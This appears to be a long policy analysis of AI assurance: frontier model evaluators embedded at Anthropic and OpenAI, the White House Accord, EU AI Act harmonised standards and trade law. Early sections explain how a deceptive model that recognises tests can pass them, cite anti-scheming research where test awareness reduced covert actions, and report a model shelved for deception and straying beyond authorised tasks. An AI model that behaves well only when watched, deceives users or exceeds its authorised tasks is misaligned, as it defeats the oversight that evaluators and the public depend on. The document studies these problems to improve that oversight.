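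Developers also add safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and running filters that block dangerous answers. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get around them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had broken the safeguards of every system they had tried, in minutes for some and hours for others. A certifier could write a minimum number of hours into a standard, but a new attack might suddenly shorten the time needed to break a system's safeguards.

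Some dangers arise before a model goes on sale, because developers use their newest models internally as agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. To judge whether an internal agent could do serious harm, an evaluator also needs the company's records of, for example, past incidents and how staff monitor the agents.

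Assessors must repeat this work when the model changes. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of the risks from Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Although that is quick for a thorough review, it is slow for anyone deciding whether to use the model on sale in November.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would deceive its users in a dangerous way. The available test catches nine out of ten such models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 per cent.

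If a deceptive model recognises the test four times out of five and behaves well whenever it does, it will pass 82 per cent of the time. A pass then lowers the assessor's estimate of the probability of deception only from 10 per cent to about 8. Running more tests of the same kind helps very little if the model recognises all of them by the same signs. A failure is still strong evidence of deception, because a safe model would have passed.

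Evaluators have some evidence that this happens. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, from 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often remarked in their chains of thought that someone was testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when models aren't being tested, and the test results don't measure how much.

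Deeper access helps evaluators deal with models that recognize when they are being tested. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought may see the model mention the test, and one who can read logs of the developer's own agents can see what models do in ordinary work. Neither method is foolproof, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Both are still better than adding more test questions, but they depend on the developer's cooperation.

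### Government institutes and private evaluators

The best-known government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Both governments first called them AI safety institutes and renamed them in 2025. Government evaluators can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks, and they don't depend on fees from developers.

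Government assessors need the developer's consent. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order under which companies can give American national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyber attacks. The agencies cannot approve or block a release. The British institute isn't a regulator either, so a developer could ignore its findings and still sell the model.

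Private evaluators tend to specialise. SecureBio works on biological risks, Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. Large consultancies are entering the field too. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Certifiers already face a shortage of auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, and the shortage of frontier evaluators is probably worse, because they have to understand how both models and companies work.

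### What evaluators may see and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some of the company's safety information would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the information and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

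METR's first results came out three weeks later. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know they are taking the conclusions largely on trust. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives them less information about confidential material. But readers of the assessment can't check METR's reasoning, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

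The right to publish seems to make some difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company would be unlikely to publicise that finding by choice. A certifier would have had no obvious way to express it, because an organisation either gets the certificate or doesn't.

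OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) in its November 2026 post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction if the finding concerns a model that millions of people already use.

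| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | The client |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Enough to audit the management system |
| What outsiders get | Findings, with redactions | Findings, with redactions and perhaps a delay | A certificate, but not normally the audit report |
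| Who checks the assessor | No accreditor | No accreditor | A national accreditation body |

The developer chooses the assessor in all three cases. Gujarat corrected the same weakness by assigning auditors at random. The certifier at least has to satisfy an accreditor that it is impartial. Under Anthropic's own conditions, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but no outside body enforces these conditions.

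Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but banks can't remove those examiners.

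Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published the terms. METR's disagreement about the threshold is some evidence against the harshest version of the charge, but the point about withdrawal still holds. The social ties are harder to judge because few people understand frontier models and many of them know one another. A rule that excluded every friend of an Anthropic employee might exclude most competent assessors.

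Accenture has a different conflict of interest, because it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI and could lose business if its evaluators found a popular model unsafe. An accreditor would ask how it keeps its evaluations separate from its deployment work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund embedded evaluators, and that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report.

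### OpenAI's decision to hold back a model

Somebody also has to act on the results of an assessment. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

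This is the clearest case so far of a standard stopping a frontier model, and OpenAI set that standard itself. It only had to decide that a model below its limit was not good enough, without proving that one above the limit would be safe.

But OpenAI wrote the standard, tested the model and made the decision, and it could relax any of these when a competitor is ahead. It has said that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. An outside assessor would be most useful at the next release, to confirm that GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, had to meet the same standard in equally hard tests. A common standard would also stop a less careful developer from gaining several weeks by having no standard of its own.

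### The White House Accord

The American government has asked developers for something like this but has not required it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

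1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

In December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The board committees will aim to meet by the same day. The auditors are thus due to be hired a month before there is any agreed minimum to audit against.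 Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

The companies seem likely to write the standards themselves. Under the Accord they meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety, and the published commitments give no role to ISO, IEC or IEEE. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." The companies know their models best, but they are competitors who would all save money if the minimum were low, and nobody else has a vote. An ISO/IEC committee would at least need support from national bodies in countries where none of the six companies has its headquarters.

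Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the Accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February to decide how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

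The Accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence means or how conflicts of interest should be handled. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A firm that helped design a company's controls could apparently audit them too, which ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid.

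This gap could give ISO/IEC 42001 a role, because Anthropic and Google's cloud business already have certificates and could presumably name their existing certifiers as external auditors. That would be cheap and quick, but the certifiers might never run a model. An evaluator like METR would examine the models but has no accreditor. Desai suggests that assessors need both kinds of expertise, and mentions a joint American offering that combines accountants' examinations of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Private schemes like this one may well reach the market before an ISO/IEC standard.

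### Bills in Congress

A law could replace the promises with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

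Government evaluators inside a company would see much the same things as METR's team, but the company couldn't withdraw their access. The power to block a model would also give a failed assessment a consequence, which voluntary certification lacks. However, President Trump opposes federal legislation, and any of these bills would need either his signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

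The regulator would need criteria to test against. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, so suitable ISO/IEC or IEEE standards could become part of American regulation. None exist yet for dangerous capabilities, so the regulator would probably turn to CAISI, which is in the same department.

### Whether the methods can become standards

Fort's 2024 paper on AI safety institutes proposes that the institutes turn what they learn from testing into international standards. They would work through several groups at once, from like-minded governments to worldwide bodies such as ISO and IEC. For example, one institute would try a test on several models, others would repeat it, and a national body would propose to SC 42 the version that gave consistent results, perhaps as a technical specification. Accreditors could then check whether private laboratories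 ran the test properly, and a country with no institute could rely on an accredited laboratory.

Part of this has begun. The institutes have joint guidance on evaluation, and SC 42 has drafts on red teaming and generated text. If the institutes' staff join the national committees that comment on those drafts, they could bring their experience into an ISO/IEC document without a new organisation.

There are two good reasons to expect frontier evaluation to stay separate instead. One is the pace of change, since a committee that had standardised METR's hardest tasks would have had to start again after Mythos 5. The other is secrecy, since a complete test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains the questions and the correct answers. An evaluator can't send those to hundreds of experts in dozens of countries, and a developer that saw them could train its model to pass.

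A separate system also has drawbacks. Without accreditation, a buyer or a foreign government has to judge each evaluator by reputation, and only a few evaluators have one. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect the assessments of two leading developers.

The secrecy problem applies mainly to the tests, and a standard for evaluators would not have to contain them. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, covers competence, impartiality, records and the reporting of results without listing what each laboratory should test. A similar standard for frontier evaluators could set the minimum access they need and require them to disclose commercial and personal ties. Their reports would have to name the model version and state when the findings expire. METR's practice of disclosing whether its conclusions depend on redacted evidence could become a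 requirement with little change.

Such a standard looks feasible within ISO and IEC's 36-month limit. It would make evaluators easier to compare and harder for developers to pressure. Accreditors could enforce it much as they enforce standards for other laboratories, though they would first have to find assessors who understand the work. It would not set a pass mark for the models. A regulator in another country would also have to accept an evaluator's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence, because redactions meant to keep information from a company's rivals also hide it from foreign governments.

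## How European law gives a voluntary standard legal effect

The European Union already has a way to give private standards legal force, and is now applying it to AI. Since 1985, EU lawmakers have written only the essential requirements for many products into law and left the technical details to standards. For example, EU law requires a kettle to be electrically safe, and a standard sets the permitted leakage current. The AI Act treats high-risk systems the same way. It requires a hiring model to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the details of what that means to standards.

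### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments sit, pass a law containing the essential requirements.
2. The Commission requests standards from one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. It made its first request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025, after the AI Act had become law.
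3. A committee writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its drafts go out for public comment, and the national bodies normally vote on the result.
4. The Commission checks whether each finished standard covers the legal requirements it was meant to cover.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

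From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

The standard is voluntary in law, but most companies have good reason to use it. A company that complies in some other way has to work out for itself what the law demands and persuade the authorities that it has done enough. Smith points out in a newsletter on the AI Act standards that this is more complex and more expensive, and gives the example of internet-connected radio equipment. Until the EU had harmonised standards for some of its cybersecurity rules, in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an outside assessor. Manufacturers that follow a harmonised standard can often assess themselves.

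The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of a provider, meaning a company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A firm that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its hiring model is accurate or that it trained the model on suitable data.

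### Which systems need an outside assessor

Most providers of high-risk AI will never have to use an outside assessor. The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first is the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page mentions software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The second is AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as the software in a surgical robot.

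According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve notified bodies, which are assessors designated by the state. The firm with the hiring model therefore assesses itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The managers who tolerated wrongly rejecting 25 per cent of qualified applicants in any group would also judge whether the model's accuracy is "appropriate".

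Unlike the holder of a voluntary certificate, the firm faces a legal penalty if it judges badly. National authorities can inspect the system after it goes on sale, and the fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the threat of a fine deters only providers who expect an inspection, and New York's audits of hiring tools illustrate the risk when authorities rarely inspect.

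The EU has closed one gap that weakened the New York law. Providers may decide for themselves that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from most of the rules, but they must still register it and document their reasons, which the authorities can ask to see. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), the Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement for these systems. The final law kept it in a shorter form.

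The provider of a biometric system, such as cameras that identify people at a distance, may do its own assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards for the Act's requirements on the system. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Products containing high-risk AI follow the procedure in their own safety law, which for many medical devices means using a notified body. Some of those laws let manufacturers avoid using a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, manufacturers can use that option only if they also apply harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

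| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, exams and other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric identification, categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards for the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires |
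| AI in machinery | Since July 2026, a matter for the machinery law, which the Commission must extend to cover AI by August 2028 |

In these cases a harmonised standard replaces the outside assessor. Finishing the European standards will therefore reduce the number of AI systems that must be independently examined, which should concern anyone who hopes standards will lead to independent certification. The EU reasons that a precise standard leaves less to judge. This works well for a kettle, because a dishonest reading of its leakage current is easy to expose, but less well for a hiring model if the standard lets the provider choose the test data.

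When a notified body takes part, it must be competent in the kind of AI it assesses and designated for it. The European Parliament and Council created a list of codes for these kinds, with separate codes for systems that process images, generative AI and AI agents, among others. EU law doesn't restrict ISO/IEC 42001 auditors in a comparable way. Bodies that already assess regulated products may also assess the AI in them for now, if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The client still chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did when TÜV Rheinland approved its breast implants.

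Frontier models mostly fall outside this arrangement. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office supervises without notified bodies. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the European Parliament and Council note that such codes give no presumption of conformity. The Act would also allow harmonised standards for these models, which could give a frontier safety standard legal effect, but the Commission has not yet requested one. Its 2025 request covers only high-risk systems.

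### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when JTC 21 needed a quality management standard, and adopting it would have saved years. The European Commission assessed it for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. The Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in the meaning of risk and the purpose of their management systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be positive or negative, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The standard is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the provider's objectives are.

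For the hiring firm, a risk under ISO/IEC 42001 could be losing a big customer or winning more customers than its staff can serve. Harm to the women whom the model wrongly rejects also counts, but the firm decides how much weight to give it. Under the AI Act, the requirements for accuracy, data and human oversight apply to the model itself, and the firm can't waive them by accepting the risk.

The Commission's brief published explanation overstates the difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act. An organisation that took its impact assessments seriously under the standard would do much of what the Act requires. The main problem is that the standard also allows an organisation to tolerate harm that the Act forbids, and a presumption of conformity would have protected that organisation too.

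EN 18286 is based on the duties in the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| Purpose | Responsible use of AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act, above all Article 17 |
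| Risk | Any effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| How much risk is acceptable | The organisation sets its own criteria | The provider has to meet the Act's requirements |
| Serious incidents | A plan for informing users, among the optional controls | Under Article 17, procedures for reporting them to the authorities |
| Legal effect in the EU | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 it covers |

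EN 18286 covers how a company works. The accuracy the law requires of the hiring model depends on other standards that JTC 21 has not finished. Smaller firms may not need all of EN 18286, because the July amendments let every small and medium-sized company meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. Previously, only the very smallest companies could do so.

CEN is meanwhile processing ISO/IEC 42001 as a separate European standard. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the text went out for comment in November 2025, and publication is expected in January 2028. If CEN's members approve it, national bodies across Europe will adopt it and companies can continue to get certificates against it, but it would not give a presumption of conformity. Europe may therefore have two official standards for managing AI, both with "EN" in their names, and a buyer could easily mistake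 a certificate for one as proof of compliance with the other.

### Missed deadlines and a change in the law

CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards, which was a year before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Smith attributes the delay partly to the size and diversity of JTC 21, which slowed agreement, and partly to the Commission's request for standards on some matters that had no established good practice. Delays are common in European standards work. The revision of a cement standard, for example, has taken more than a decade.

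In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their structure and scope, the level of detail in their requirements, and how they fitted together.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted "exceptional measures" to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing them would then see the texts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that comments from the enquiry would then be addressed in the next version of each standard.

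A small drafting group favours people who already had the time and money to be active, and leaves everyone else to comment on a nearly finished text. Postponing the comments is worse, because if a consumer group finds a real mistake in a draft, companies could be using the uncorrected version, with a presumption of conformity, while the committee prepares the next one. The Commission could refuse to publish the reference, but it is also under pressure to make the standards available.

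CEN-CENELEC said the measures were temporary and that it had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in European standards work. It said the working groups would still comment and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. This is a fair defence of the consultation, but it doesn't explain why a valid criticism should be addressed only in a second edition.

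EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, went through a formal vote. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert also reports that the Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the publication five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

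By then the EU had changed the law to allow for the missing standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. The rules for Annex III systems would have applied six months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and the rules for products after twelve months, with a final date for each. Opinion was divided, according to Niestadt. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready, while CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, preferred fixed dates. Civil society groups opposed reopening the Act, and the consumer organisation BEUC worried about the delay.

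Regulation 2026/1744 set fixed dates for the rules to apply, moving them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fixed dates are better than the Commission's original plan, under which slow progress in a private committee could have delayed people's legal protection up to a final date. But companies will have to comply without a full set of standards if JTC 21 is late again.

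The delay can have effects beyond its sixteen months because a system already on sale when the rules begin can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. The hiring firm therefore has a reason to launch its model before December 2027 and avoid major changes afterwards. AI developers update their products often, so many will lose this exemption fairly soon, but how many and how soon will depend on which updates the authorities regard as significant. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

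Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave the position of the other standards on 10 July 2026.

| Draft | Subject | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July |
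| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished, comments being processed |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

The two standards that matter most to the hiring model are the furthest behind. Their consultations were due to start only in September, so they had little chance of being ready by the end of 2026, even under the accelerated procedure. There is still time before December 2027, but the Commission also has to review each finished standard, and companies need some months to apply it.

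### Who should decide what is fair

Standards for kettles mostly settle engineering questions, but a harmonised standard that limited how many qualified women a hiring model may wrongly reject would largely decide what protection against discrimination means in practice. Critics object that private committees should not make such decisions, particularly if industry dominates the committees and the public can't see how they work.

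Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It relied partly on a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone that damaged a building, and the court held that the harmonised standard for the stone was part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it. The court also expected the Commission to monitor the writing of such standards in detail. If harmonised standards are law, the group argued, the people who write them should have to work as openly as others who help make law.

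It said a few large companies dominated JTC 21, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission replied that in a survey of JTC 21's working groups, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

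Neither claim is easy to check. The Commission has no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies, and outsiders can't tell without the disclosure that the campaigners asked for. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because some experts have far more paid time for drafting than others.

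Public-interest groups have a much stronger position in JTC 21 than in SC 42. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU helps to pay for this work, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000. These grants have to cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery, and a large AI company could easily afford to spend as much.

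The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so AI providers would have to leave the committee, which would lose people who know how the systems work. That is a good reason to let them stay but a poor one for keeping their affiliations secret, because requiring participants to name their employers and clients would exclude nobody. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct instead tells participants who use information from a meeting not to reveal other participants' identities or affiliations without consent.

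### Selling the text of the law

CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, as ISO and IEC do, so people may have to pay to read a harmonised standard even though it forms part of EU law. For example, a rejected job applicant who suspected discrimination would have to buy the standard to find out what the hiring firm was supposed to do.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this by asking the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that are part of EU law.

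The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once the Official Journal has published their references. Anyone should therefore now be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission, although online shops still charge for it. Filing a request is inconvenient, but much better than having no right to see the text.

The judgment doesn't help people who want to influence a standard before it takes effect. The Commission says that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants, so another court case could extend the right of access.

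The ruling also gives ISO and IEC less reason to want their standards to have legal effect in Europe. If the EU made one of them a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to give the text to anyone who asked, and both organisations depend on income from selling their standards.

### What keeps the committees in check

Defenders of the system answer the charge of private lawmaking by pointing to controls outside the committee. One is the public enquiry, during which anyone can comment on a draft, usually through a national standards body. Outsiders can point out mistakes this way but cannot vote, and under the accelerated procedure the committee may not act on their comments until the next edition.

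The Commission's review is a stronger control. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. They can warn the committee early if a draft departs from the law. The officials assess the finished standards against a checklist, which covers whether the requirements leave room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the test results. A bias standard that let each company pick its own limit should have trouble passing. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is good evidence that the review is more than a formality.

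But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard satisfies the law. A limit on wrongful rejections is both a technical detail and a decision about rights. Either 15 or 25 per cent could count as "appropriate" under the Act, so the Commission would struggle to justify rejecting either on legal grounds. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by setting the most important limits themselves, but they would then have to agree on them and keep them up to date.

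Member states and the European Parliament can also object after the reference appears in the Official Journal. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

As a last resort, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. The AI Act allows this when standards are late or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, among other cases. Elected governments would have more influence over common specifications than over standards, because member states' representatives vote on them. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might issue guidance in the meantime, but guidance does not create a presumption of conformity. Common specifications put little pressure on a late standards committee because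 nobody has begun to draft them, and the Commission would need many of the same experts to do so.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Anjinho found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, had reviewed their work meaningfully, and was trying to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged it to press for greater openness and made several suggestions. The headline on the announcement, European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised that request more than the finding of no maladministration.

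The decision counts against the claim that the Commission approves whatever the committees send it. It does not settle whether private committees should be making choices about discrimination, because the Ombudsman can examine only how EU institutions behave. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. The Commission can encourage them to publish more about their meetings and members, and the obvious standards to start with are those on bias and data.

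## National sovereignty and the acceptance of foreign certificates

EN 18286 gives a developer a legal advantage in Europe, but not in the United States or China. To sell the same system there, the developer has to satisfy local authorities, who may insist on repeating every test. Governments often defend their right to do so in the name of sovereignty, a word that covers several different claims.

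### Three decisions that states want to keep

1. A state may want to decide how much risk is acceptable. One country may tolerate hospital software that overlooks one urgent patient in 20, while another insists on one in 50.
2. It may want to decide who can inspect systems and data on its territory.
3. It may want to decide whose certificate opens its market.

ISO and IEC cannot make a government adopt a limit, admit an auditor or accept a certificate, so a voluntary standard leaves these decisions to the state.

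An auditor gets access through a contract with the company, but local law can override the contract. For example, China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A private certifier is not such a body, but a company might still hesitate to open its records to one working for a foreign regulator.

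A state can give up part of one decision and keep control of the others. It can accept a foreign laboratory's measurements but apply its own limit to them, or admit foreign auditors but ignore their certificates. Certification across borders therefore requires governments to trust other countries' assessors, but it requires much less agreement about acceptable risk than they sometimes fear.

### What trade law adds

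The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* puts some pressure on governments to use international standards. It binds all members of the World Trade Organization, including the United States, China and the EU.

Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a compulsory technical regulation must use the relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for it, even if those standards are only nearly finished. The government may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting health.

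Under Article 2.5, if a regulation serves one of the objectives named in the agreement and complies with the relevant international standards, a WTO panel will presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade until another country shows otherwise. The legal commentary *Tuna* (2012) describes these effects as both offensive and defensive, since a country can use a standard to attack another country's rule or to protect its own.

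*EC–Sardines* (2002) tested the duty in Article 2.4. European rules reserved the name "sardines" on canned fish for a single species. Peru wanted to sell a Pacific species under names like "Peruvian sardines", which an international food standard allowed. The WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, found that Europe had not used the standard as a basis for its rules.

The Appellate Body rejected Europe's argument that only standards adopted by consensus count. This could matter for AI because ISO and IEC can publish a technical specification even if more than a quarter of the voters object. A country that voted against a specification on testing AI might still have to use it. The Appellate Body also rejected Europe's argument that a "rational relationship" between a rule and a standard is enough for the rule to be based on the standard. It said that a rule cannot be based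 on a standard it contradicts, and that a government may not use only the parts of a standard it likes.

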